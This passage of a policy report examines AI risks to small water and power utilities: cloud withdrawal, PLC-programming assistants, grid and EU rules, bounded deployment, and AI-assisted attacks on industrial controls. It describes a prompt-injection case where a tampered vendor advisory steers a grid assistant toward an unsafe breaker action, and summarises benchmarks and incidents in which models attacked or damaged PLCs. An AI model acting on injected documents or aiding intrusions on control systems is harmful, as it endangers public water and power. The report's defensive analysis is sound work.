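| Right to leave a provider | Shared until the customer leaves | Shared until then | Shared until then | Shared until then |
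| Two clouds | Separate, with some of the same chip suppliers | Mostly separate | Separate | Separate, unless both use one login service |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer disconnected regions for classified US government work. These regions have no link to the internet, so an empty DNS record in Virginia wouldn't affect them, but they could still have the same flaw. After the October outage, AWS turned off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide, which suggests that the error could have occurred in other regions too. A town's waterworks can't normally buy space in a disconnected region. It might qualify for AWS GovCloud, which US citizens run on US soil, but GovCloud is connected to the internet.

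A **sovereign cloud** is meant to keep data and operations under the control of one country or bloc. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with staff who live in the EU and separate login and billing systems, and says the cloud can keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it and supplies the software. The June order covered foreigners everywhere, so Amazon could not lawfully have kept offering Fable 5 to Europeans from a data centre in Germany. In France, local companies run Microsoft's and Google's software in clouds they own. This makes it harder for an American order to shut those clouds down, although they would eventually need security updates from the United States.

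Anyone can download an **open-weight model** and run it without the developer's permission. An export order can't disable a copy that a utility already has. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at four bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a single workstation graphics card. A model that size may be enough for an assistant that searches pump manuals. A demand forecast doesn't need a language model and could run on an ordinary office computer. The utility would have to choose and test any new versions itself, which is hard for a town with two IT staff. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, and some governments want to keep Chinese models out of infrastructure.

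Having hardware on site doesn't make an operator independent if someone else controls it. AWS Outposts, for example, puts Amazon's equipment in the customer's own building. During the October outage, AWS also had problems with Outposts lifecycle operations, which probably include setting up and replacing this equipment.

In *Build for the Off Switch*, Nieboer recommends keeping several fallback models, including open-weight ones, and storing prompts and tests outside any one provider. This is sensible advice for a software vendor with many customers. Nieboer also points out that if many firms run AI on their own sites, the equipment will be less efficient, and grid planners will find its power demand harder to predict.

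**Exit rights** help a utility only if it has time to move. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within 30 days, but Anthropic's customers had no notice on 12 June. A contract can't override a government order, but it can require a vendor to hand over data in a usable format and keep a tested substitute ready.

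**Using two clouds** protects better against accidents. A faulty configuration change caused a large outage in Microsoft's cloud on 29 October 2025, nine days after Amazon's, so a customer who could use either would have avoided most of the trouble. Suppose each cloud is down for 15 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about a minute and a half a year. But if the utility needs the same login service to use either cloud, and that service is down for two hours a year, the utility will lose access to both for those two hours.

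The backup also has to be running already. During the outage, customers who tried to start spare servers in Virginia often couldn't. Those who already kept copies of their DynamoDB data in another region could use them, though the copies weren't fully up to date. Copies kept in the same part of the world may not survive an attack. The American Security Project reports that Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026.

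A utility that uses hosted AI needs a second model from a different developer, preferably one it can run itself. A second cloud provider would not have helped anyone who needed Fable 5, because Anthropic withdrew it from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

### What grid security rules allow

NERC's security standards for the North American grid were written for equipment in a utility's own buildings, though they don't explicitly forbid cloud services. For control systems whose loss could seriously affect the grid, an operator has to identify the devices involved, control who can physically reach them and keep evidence of both. A cloud customer usually can't tell which server is running its program, so in practice operators keep these systems out of commercial clouds.

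The rules are looser for information. Since January 2024, revised standards have given operators a clear way to store sensitive documents, such as diagrams of control networks, with a cloud provider, as long as the operators control who can read them. The standards often don't cover forecasting and maintenance planning, provided that losing them wouldn't quickly affect the grid.

NERC began a project in 2023 to write rules for running control systems in the cloud, and its drafting team was still working on them in 2025. Any new standard also needs an industry vote and approval from the federal energy regulator, and operators then usually get a year or more to comply, so the present barrier will probably last for some time. One drawback is that some security vendors now offer their newest monitoring tools only as cloud services. On the other hand, NERC rated insiders as the most serious threat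 in a January 2026 assessment, according to American Security Project, and moving a control system to the cloud would add the provider's staff to the people who could misuse it.

American water utilities have no comparable federal standard, so the town could move its SCADA system to a commercial cloud next year. If the connection then failed, staff would have to drive to each tank to read its water level.

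## Equipment vendors, contractors and staff who use AI

A utility can keep its control system out of the cloud and still have pumps that run on code written by a language model. Engineers and contractors occasionally reprogram programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and the main suppliers now sell AI assistants for the programming software.

### Assistants in PLC programming software

Engineers program Siemens PLCs in an application called TIA Portal. In 2026 Siemens launched an AI agent for it that can write and test PLC code, fix errors and configure devices and networks, according to Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*. The engineer describes a task, and the agent reads the project, breaks the task into steps and checks its own output. Siemens says engineers will now review output rather than build from scratch. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that the agent is available to more than 600,000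 TIA Portal users. Far fewer may use it, since just over 100 companies took part in the pilot.

The finished code runs on the PLC as fixed rules, but the assistant depends on language models in the cloud. An earlier version of the assistant, on sale since July 2024, used one of OpenAI's GPT models through Microsoft's cloud, according to *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*. *Engineering Copilot TIA*, a set of Siemens slides (Isoketo, 2026), says the company processes customers' input in the cloud to answer their questions but doesn't keep it there.

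A utility can refuse Siemens's agent, because it requires a separate subscription. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens showcases the future of autonomous production at SPS 2025* (2025) reports that users could also turn individual functions of the previous version on or off. But Siemens offers a free one-month trial, so an engineer might start using the agent without the purchasing department knowing.

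Rockwell's assistant can write a routine, assign a program to a particular controller and schedule when it runs, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*. It can explain safety-related code but can't change it. An engineer can block its access to a project, but the setting applies only to that engineer and the project currently open, according to Rockwell Automation's *Enable FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*. The default is on according to that page but off according to another version of it, so a utility with five engineers who all work on ten projects would have 50 settings to check.

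Emerson makes control systems for power stations and waterworks. In July 2025 it launched the Ovation Virtual Advisor, which answers operators' questions, monitors the health of controllers and networks, and suggests repairs (Emerson, 2025). Its models run on a server inside the plant, so it would keep working if the internet connection failed. According to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, the plant has to buy the server from Emerson and pay for a subscription. A plant can therefore easily refuse the product and is unlikely to acquire it by accident. The product page doesn't describe a way to switch it off later, so buyers would need to ask Emerson whether they can.

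Schneider Electric, another large supplier, has an AI assistant that generates and explains code for its EcoStruxure Automation Expert software. The assistant has its own installation instructions (Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Automation Expert AI Assistant, User Guide* (2025)), which suggests that engineers can choose not to install it.

A utility can therefore choose not to buy any of these four products, but it may have less choice about hardware. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that AI may need an internet connection to work.

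### A contractor's repair

Small utilities often hire a system integrator, a company that programs and connects control equipment, instead of employing their own programmers. MTDCNC reports that Siemens markets its assistant to integrators as well as manufacturers. An integrator can buy a subscription and use the assistant on a customer's PLCs without the customer having to approve the purchase.

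Suppose a pump in our town repeatedly fails to start. The integrator's technician connects remotely, opens the project and asks the assistant what is preventing the pump from starting. The assistant finds a timer that prevents a restart for ten minutes and suggests a new routine with a one-minute delay. The technician accepts it and the pump starts. But the original programmer had chosen ten minutes to let the motor cool, and three weeks later the motor burns out. The utility's invoice for the technician's two hours of work doesn't mention AI.

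A technician could make the same mistake without an assistant, but would probably have had to read more of the program first. Nobody else in an organisation can see a user's conversations with Rockwell's Copilot, so the technician's employer might not be able to find out afterwards what it suggested. Rockwell also warns that the Copilot may give inaccurate answers unless users send it an update command after changing a project by hand, which a technician in a hurry could easily forget.

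Rockwell's ban on changing safety-related code would help only if the timer were in the part of the program reserved for safety functions. At a small pumping station, the timer would more likely be in the ordinary code.

The utility's best protection is to keep its own copy of every PLC program and compare it with the controller after each visit. The comparison shows every changed line, whether a person or a model wrote it. But someone has to understand those lines, and a town without a programmer would need to pay a second contractor to review them. The town could limit these reviews to changes that affect pumps and chemical dosing, and skip those that only rename an alarm.

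### Fault logs in public chatbots

Staff can also use AI that is not part of an industrial product. When a PLC reports an unfamiliar fault, an engineer can paste the log into a public chatbot and get a suggestion within seconds. The log may contain device names, network addresses and software versions, which would help an intruder. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and similar engineering data remain useful to attackers for a long time. If the engineer uses a personal account, the utility has no record of the data shared or the advice received.

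Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) opens by addressing engineers who have pasted PLC code into a general AI tool and then spent half an hour correcting the result. Siemens evidently expects its customers to recognise the habit, but the piece is an advertisement and doesn't show how many engineers do this.

Surveys of wider groups suggest that unapproved use is common. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people online in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57% had hidden their use. In health care, the publisher Wolters Kluwer surveyed more than 500 people at US hospitals and health systems for a report released in early 2026. Nearly a fifth had used an unapproved AI tool, and about 40% knew of colleagues who had. Wolters Kluwer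 sells approved tools to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones. But people may not admit to breaking rules, even in an anonymous survey.

Neither result applies directly to a control room, where many computers have no internet access. But an engineer can still photograph the screen with a phone and upload the photo to an AI tool.

Samsung banned public chatbots on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Such a ban can't stop staff from using chatbots on their own devices, and it doesn't solve the problems they were using chatbots to solve. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving staff an approved tool that keeps logs and restricts access to data. For our utility, this could be a small open-weight model on a workstation, loaded with the utility's pump manuals. But if the approved tool gives much worse answers than the public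 one, some engineers will go back to using public chatbots on their phones.

### What operators should demand from vendors

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, and they organised it around four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how models fail and how to check their output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor.
2. **Consider whether OT needs it.** Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job.
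3. **Establish governance and testing.** Somebody has to be responsible for each system, and engineers should test it away from live equipment first.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** A plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control when a model fails.

The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts in which the vendor describes every AI feature. The vendor should also supply a software bill of materials, disclose where its models run, and notify the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately. A data policy should state whether the vendor may train models on the plant's readings. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection, and should be able to turn AI features on or off.

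Emerson's advisor meets the request for on-site operation. Siemens' assistant apparently doesn't, since *Why Engineering Copilot TIA Standard?* describes the preview version as a managed service, with Siemens providing the AI and cloud infrastructure. Each engineer controls Rockwell's switch individually, but a utility would want one setting that its manager could apply to everyone.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make decisions about physical safety, partly because the models tend to invent plausible but false information. At the waterworks, a language model shouldn't decide whether to shut off the chlorine pump, but it may draft the maintenance schedule or explain an alarm. The agencies don't forbid a model from advising the operator who makes the safety decision, though they warn that false information could lead that person into unsafe conditions.

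The guidance's wording also leaves a gap. A model that writes the code for an automatic chlorine cut-off makes no decision when the chlorine level rises, because the PLC then follows fixed rules. But an error in that code could do as much harm as a bad decision by the model. Rockwell's rule that its assistant can't modify safety code is stricter on this point than the guidance.

### The EU's rules for safety components

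The EU AI Act is binding, but it covers much less. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must keep logs and assign competent staff to oversee the system.

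These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also clarifies what a safety component is. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, optimisation or automation don't have one.

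In May the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises the guidelines' examples. An AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system would be high-risk, and so would a model that looks for anomalies in critical grid functions. A model that forecasts electricity demand would not be high-risk if other equipment handled safety, nor would a model that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems, or a model used only for cyber security.

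On this reading, the high-risk rules probably don't cover AI assistants for PLC programming, because their purpose is to assist engineers. They probably don't cover a public chatbot that explains a fault log either, for the same reason. The law therefore does little about any of the three ways AI reached the plant in the examples above.

An AI model that adjusts chlorine doses to save money is harder to classify. Its purpose is optimisation, but a wrong dose could make people ill. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can also count as a safety component because of the consequences of its failure, whatever its purpose. The amended definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still includes components whose failure endangers health. A vendor that markets its dosing model as a cost-saving tool might therefore still have to comply.

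According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines apply the infrastructure category only to operators that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same dosing model could therefore be high-risk in a large city's water system but not in a small town's, because the smaller operator may not be designated.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a private water company could avoid the rules for years by installing its model in November 2027.

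### Bounded deployment on a power grid

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose bounded deployment for high-risk uses of AI. They would give the AI narrow permissions, isolate it, let it access other software only through a controlled intermediary, require human approval and provide a way to undo changes.

In their example, a transmission operator's assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered. The table lists one possible set of limits.

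| Task | What the assistant may read | What it may change | Who approves | If it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incidents | Copies of alarms and incident tickets | The suggested order of tickets | The shift engineer | Engineers sort tickets by fixed priorities |
| Planning maintenance | Manuals, repair records, approved vendor advisories | Draft work orders | The maintenance planner | The planner uses the regular schedule |
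| Advising on switching | Approved procedures, a copy of the grid diagram | Nothing | The control-room operator and a second engineer | Operators use written procedures |

Suppose the attacker alters a vendor's advisory to recommend opening a heavily loaded circuit breaker. Under these limits, the advisory shouldn't reach the assistant until an engineer has confirmed it with the vendor. If it gets through anyway, the assistant can only display the recommendation, because it has no connection to the breaker. The operator then runs a conventional grid calculation, which shows that opening the breaker would overload a neighbouring line, and the second engineer refuses to approve the order.

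Most of the protection comes from the checks. If the assistant suggests 20 switching actions a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, it makes about seven unsafe suggestions a year. An operator who catches 95% of them will miss one roughly every three years. If the grid calculation catches 95% of those the operator misses, an unsafe action gets through only about once in 55 years. This arithmetic applies to accidents, but an attacker would look for an action that appears safe in the calculation too, perhaps by tampering with the grid diagram as well. The calculation should therefore use data from a separate source.

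Removing the AI assistant has to be simple enough for a shift supervisor to do at night without calling the vendor. The supervisor disables the assistant's account and stops the feed of copied data. Nothing else in the control room takes instructions from the assistant, so operators can continue with their written procedures. Engineers then quarantine the altered advisory, keep the logs and review every work order the assistant has drafted since the advisory arrived. Staff can do this calmly only if they have practised, for example by working one shift a month with the assistant off.

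Human approval is the weakest part of the arrangement. An operator who has accepted 500 good suggestions may barely read the next one, particularly during a storm. Thapa and colleagues warn that people may have formal authority to intervene without having effective control. They also list bounded deployment among the subjects that need further research, so operators can't yet buy a design with a long record of use in control rooms.

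The limits also apply to each operator separately. If 30 grid companies use the same assistant and receive the same altered advisory, each company has to catch the alteration itself. Each would suffer less damage than if the assistant could open breakers itself, but one altered advisory could still harm all 30.

Excluding AI would stop this attack completely, but it would also deprive the operator of the assistant's help and would not address the risks from contractors or phones. The operator loses fairly little by excluding AI from switching actions, where a mistake could black out a city and written procedures already exist. Sorting tickets is a better place to start with bounded deployment, because an engineer can correct a sorting mistake in a few minutes.

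### What a small utility can enforce

The agencies describe all actions under the December 2025 guidance as voluntary, so a vendor can refuse every request in it without breaking any rule. The guidance gains legal force only when a regulator adopts it or a buyer puts it in a contract.

NERC's standards already require large North American grid operators to plan for risks from vendors, and operators can add questions about AI to that process. Water utilities don't have an equivalent requirement. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October.

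The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. A town with 50 Siemens controllers can't expect Siemens to rewrite its terms. Small utilities also had no obvious voice in the guidance, which names the oil company BP and five technology and security companies as contributors, alongside unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations.

Utilities could bargain together. A hundred towns with 50 controllers each would have 5,000 controllers between them, and a state association could write one set of AI clauses for all the towns. Small utilities could also copy the terms a large city has already negotiated. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators in the EU can use their procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

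A town has more influence over its integrator, which may have only a dozen customers. It can require the integrator to ask before using AI on the town's PLC programs, hand over a copy of the code after every change, and test pumps and alarms before leaving. The town couldn't easily detect a technician who used AI secretly, but the copy and the tests would still be useful.

The utility can take some measures without anyone else's agreement. It can decline the subscriptions and keep a dedicated laptop for programming PLCs, with no internet connection, so that a cloud-based assistant won't work on it. The integrator's technician would then have to drive to the pumping station to use the laptop, which would make each repair slower and more expensive.

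## Fast attackers and slowly changing systems

A utility can keep AI assistants off the laptop that programs its PLCs, but attackers will still use frontier AI. This may be the hardest problem for a slow track. A waterworks that updates its software once a year faces attackers whose tools improve every few months.

Obscurity used to give industrial equipment some protection. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that learning how to wreck a plant takes years in an industry, which attackers have generally not had. AI models can now supply some of that knowledge, though so far they have done more damage in laboratories than in real plants.

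### Laboratory tests

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one of the more realistic tests, connected AI agents built on five families of language models to four commercial PLCs, which controlled four simulated processes. Each agent had a harmful goal and a network connection to the PLC, but no details of how the PLC was set up. In 75 of 240 runs (31%), the agent pushed the process into the harmful state and kept it there. In 98 runs, it never read valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed something that mattered to the process but couldn't sustain the full effect.

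A run took about half an hour of PLC time on average, so an attacker would have time to try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about two-thirds of the time. In a real plant, though, a failed attempt might set off an alarm. Once agents had made a relevant change, they reached the goal in 64% of runs with detailed readings of the process and 44% without, so a utility has reason to guard its live readings as well as its controls.

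Models also perform much better with specialised tools. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about a digital substation, a part of the grid where networked devices operate the circuit breakers. Most tasks involved reading files or recorded network traffic, but 21 involved a live simulated device. On those 21, GPT-5.1 scored about 60% with ordinary software and 98% with tools the researchers had written for substations. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, went from about 26% to 82%. Somebody has to write such tools only once, so the models' weaker performance without them may not protect substations for long.

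AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these tests, an attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills. The networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

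AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued, the length would grow nearly sixfold between one annual patch and the next. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, though AISI has only a few tasks long enough to test them.

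Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on tests by Frenos, an industrial security company, in which ten unnamed models made 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. Safeguards might explain some of the gap, but outsiders can't check this without the models' names.

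Researchers at the security company Forescout tried a harder task, using Claude to adapt a working attack on one PLC to a related model, and succeeded on the real device. The last stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74, and an expert had to steer Claude away from dead ends. When the team tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently destroyed the PLC. Forescout concedes that the same expert might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI.

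### Attacks on real utilities

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude for most of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified a gateway to the control system and flagged it as a valuable target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the utility's operational technology. Dragos also says that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that the models involved made the attack faster but contributed no new industrial techniques.

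The Monterrey attacker was unusual only in the choice of victim. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned, all linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, they had used AI at every stage of an attack. Anthropic chose accounts with plenty of evidence, so the study doesn't show how common each use is.

In August five US agencies warned of a campaign against the controllers in our town's pumping stations. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against several Siemens models, including the S7-1200. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption, and wrote that AI had "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to develop such scripts.

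Other attacks that summer did cause disruption. TechCentral.ie reports that US authorities suspect Iranian groups of attacking water systems in at least 12 states, where operators temporarily couldn't monitor their equipment or log in. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant that didn't affect the wider power supply.

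AI's part in these disruptions is uncertain. The August warning concerned a type of device also involved in the water attacks, but TechCentral.ie reports that it wasn't clear whether the same groups were responsible. Many of the victims were also easy targets. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) write in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene, and that the summer's attackers exploited this weakness.

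By autumn there was much more evidence of AI in attacks generally. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultancy's review of government and industry notices, reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack software, some at critical infrastructure operators. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in such attacks from September, and some led to downtime. Both agencies found that the software lets attackers try more targets in less time but exploits familiar weaknesses. Ampyx Cyber also cites a Reuters survey of 16 companies, mostly in incident response, technology and insurance. Most saw 30% to 100% more breaches in October than before. Those figures cover every kind of organisation, so they don't show how often AI attacks reach a control loop.

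### Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and the PHP emergency

AI also increases the number of known flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, in every major operating system and web browser. The company then launched Project Glasswing, in which large technology and security firms use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Micah Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, calls the project an emergency response to a gap that opened before Anthropic had released the model.

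At a water utility, most of these flaws are in the control room, where computers run Windows or Linux and operators use browsers. PLCs usually run small specialised operating systems, which may have just as many flaws but which fewer people have examined.

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit the programming language PHP found two critical flaws, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could be fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

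By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A pump controller with fixed rules doesn't run PHP, though a utility's billing site or maintenance portal might. The BBC could restrict access within hours and install a fix soon after, but a utility with a PHP-based maintenance portal might have had to wait for its vendor to test the fix first.

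### Whether stable code becomes safer

An older argument favours slow systems. Geer cites research by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter showing that the same people can rid stable code of flaws if they keep maintaining it. Each repair removes a flaw, and nobody is adding new ones along with new features.

Ozment and Schechter's 2006 study followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been in the code from the start. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly, and the typical one lasted at least 2.6 years. Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter did their study.

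Whether AI strengthens their argument depends on who repairs the code. Suppose an old control-room program contains 100 unknown flaws, and people find 5% of the remaining ones each year. They find five in the first year, and about 60 are left after ten years. If AI finds 50% a year instead, the vendor has to repair 50 flaws in the first year, but hardly any remain after ten. From the fifth year on, AI finds fewer flaws each year than people would have. The utility gets a much safer program if it can cope with the first few years.

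This assumes the vendor fixes every flaw without adding another and the utility installs the fixes. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product, attackers can use the same AI models to find the same 100 flaws, and nobody will fix them. Whether AI strengthens or weakens the case for old software therefore depends on whether someone still actively maintains it.

Geer adds a qualification about reused code, citing research which found that attackers discover flaws sooner in code they already know, so a popular library can be riskier than an obscure one. AI reduces the advantage of obscurity. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint, who says an attacker might now spend "$3 and three minutes" with a language model on a technique that works against only one organisation. The figure comes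 from an interview, and Forescout's work on a single PLC cost far more. But an unusual controller is probably less safe than it was in 2022.

### How long a flaw stays open

Suppose a utility installs patches every P days, and an exploit, a working way to use a flaw, appears E days after the flaw becomes public. Flaws become public at random times, so the wait until the next patch day can be anything from 0 to P days. If the wait is shorter than E, the utility patches in time. The chance that it is longer is (P − E)/P, and in those cases the system is exposed for (P − E)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average for all flaws:

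mean exposure per flaw = (P − E)² / (2P)

The formula holds as long as E is no greater than P. If exploits take longer than that to appear, the exposure is zero.

| Utility installs patches | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 7 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0 days | 0 days | 3 days |
| Every 30 days | 0 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| Every 90 days | 20 days | 38 days | 44 days |
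| Every year | 154 days | 176 days | 182 days |

Faster exploits proportionally increase exposure most for organisations that patch often. If exploits arrive 29 days sooner, an office that patches monthly goes from no exposure to two weeks per flaw. A waterworks that patches yearly was already exposed for about five months per flaw, so its exposure grows by only 18%. If the number of flaws doubles, however, the waterworks' total exposure doubles. By this measure, the number of flaws found matters more to a slow system than how fast attackers exploit them.

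An attacker may need only one flaw, which weakens this conclusion. Suppose a utility patches a program yearly, and an average of one new flaw in it is published each year. If exploits appear 30 days after publication, the program has at least one exploitable flaw about 32% of the time. One-day exploits would raise this to 37%, while a second flaw each year, still with 30-day exploits, would raise it to 50%. With ten new flaws a year and 30-day exploits, the program is exploitable 82% of the time. Doubling the number of flaws raises this only to 87%, while one-day exploits raise it to 90%. The number of flaws matters most for simple software that has few of them, such as the program in a PLC.

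The formula also assumes that a fix exists as soon as the flaw becomes public, that the utility installs every available fix on patch day, and that attackers can reach the system. In OT, the first two assumptions are often false. If a PLC has ten years of service left and will never receive a patch, P is effectively ten years, and each new flaw stays open for five years on average. The formula also leaves out flaws that attackers find before anyone else. An attacker who knows of a flaw 60 days before it becomes public has 60 extra days to use it, however often the utility patches.

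### Taking controllers off the internet

Owners can't realistically patch a pumping station every week, but they can control whether its systems are reachable from the internet. The five agencies tell every PLC owner to keep the device offline. Ampyx Cyber considers this more useful than faster patching, and cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which counted 134,000 industrial systems that anyone can reach online.

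Some owners don't know that their systems are among them. The agencies warn that this can happen when an integrator has set up its own remote access. In our town, the integrator might have added a mobile modem years ago so its technician could fix faults from home, and the town would first have to find it.

The technician could then connect through a single secured gateway. Suppose the PLCs have two new flaws a year, the town patches them yearly, and attackers can exploit each flaw after one day. Counting each flaw separately, the PLCs would be exposed for about 363 days a year. A gateway with ten new flaws a year, patched weekly, would be exposed for about 26 days. The town can keep its slowly patched PLCs behind internet-facing equipment that it can patch quickly.

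The PLCs are still vulnerable to anyone who gets through the gateway. If hundreds of towns buy the same gateway, a flaw in it could expose them all on the same day. A password kept the Monterrey attacker out of the industrial gateway. Taking controllers off the internet would not have done so by itself, because the attacker entered through the office network.

Small utilities may find even this difficult because, as Kramer and colleagues note, many lack the staff and money for cyber security. Blocking public access costs little if a town never uses it. A town that does use it has to buy and patch the gateway, or send someone to the pumping station. Cutting every connection would cost even more.

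Steffenson, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, would go further and design systems so that a digital attack cannot cause the worst outcomes. For example, the town could install a chlorine pump that is physically too small to deliver a dangerous dose. An intruder could still turn the pump off, but no flaw in the controller could make it deliver enough chlorine to poison anyone. A smaller pump costs little when the old one needs replacing anyway, but it may be too small for an emergency that requires extra chlorine.

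### Early access for defenders

AI companies can give defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Suppose the vendor of our alarm program uses such a model and sends each fix to utilities 90 days before the flaw becomes public. This has the same effect as adding 90 days to E. If exploits appear one day after publication, average exposure would fall from 182 days to 103 for a utility that patches yearly, and to zero for one that patches monthly.

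A vendor would struggle to keep the flaw secret for 90 days, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed, and Alspach reports that AI helps them analyse patches. Sending the fix first to the few utilities that can install it immediately would reduce the chance of a leak, but the slowest utilities would wait longest for it.

Early access also uncovers more flaws. If the vendor finds 40 a year instead of 10 and publishes them all, a utility that patches yearly has four times as much exposure to published flaws. If attackers would soon have found the extra 30 anyway, the utility still gains, because fixes now exist. If attackers would not have found them for a decade, the utility is worse off. The spread of capable open-weight models makes the first case more likely.

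Most utilities would benefit only indirectly, through their vendors. Sabin's October article reports that the White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to help infrastructure operators. In Texas, a pilot scheme tests water systems for weaknesses at no cost to the utilities. These tests are useful, but a town with two IT staff may not be able to fix every weakness they find.

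Early access leaves the control loop free of AI, but the people who protect it come to depend on a frontier AI company. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June showed that a government can end such access within days. If access ended, the pumps would keep running, but the vendor would lose its main way of finding flaws while attackers kept whatever models they had. The separation would already have failed by the stricter standard of no AI in engineering, maintenance or security work. Keeping an open-weight model as a backup would reduce the vendor's dependence.

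### AI on a test bench

AI can also help defenders without connecting to the plant. A laboratory can set up a spare PLC with the same program as the one at the pumping station and let an AI model search both for flaws. Engineers confirm each finding, write or review a fix, and test it on the spare. The utility then installs the fix during a planned outage. People check everything the model produces before it reaches the plant, with a formal proof where the program is short enough.

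Forescout's destroyed PLC shows why the model should work on a spare. The tool was following instructions and made an ordinary mistake. On a bench, the mistake destroyed only one PLC, but at a live pumping station it would have left the town without a working controller.

AI may make this kind of work affordable for rare equipment. Wieczorek points out that only 12 examples of some systems may exist in the world, too few for a security company to develop a product for them. He thinks AI agents could adapt protection to each system. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the economic argument is plausible.

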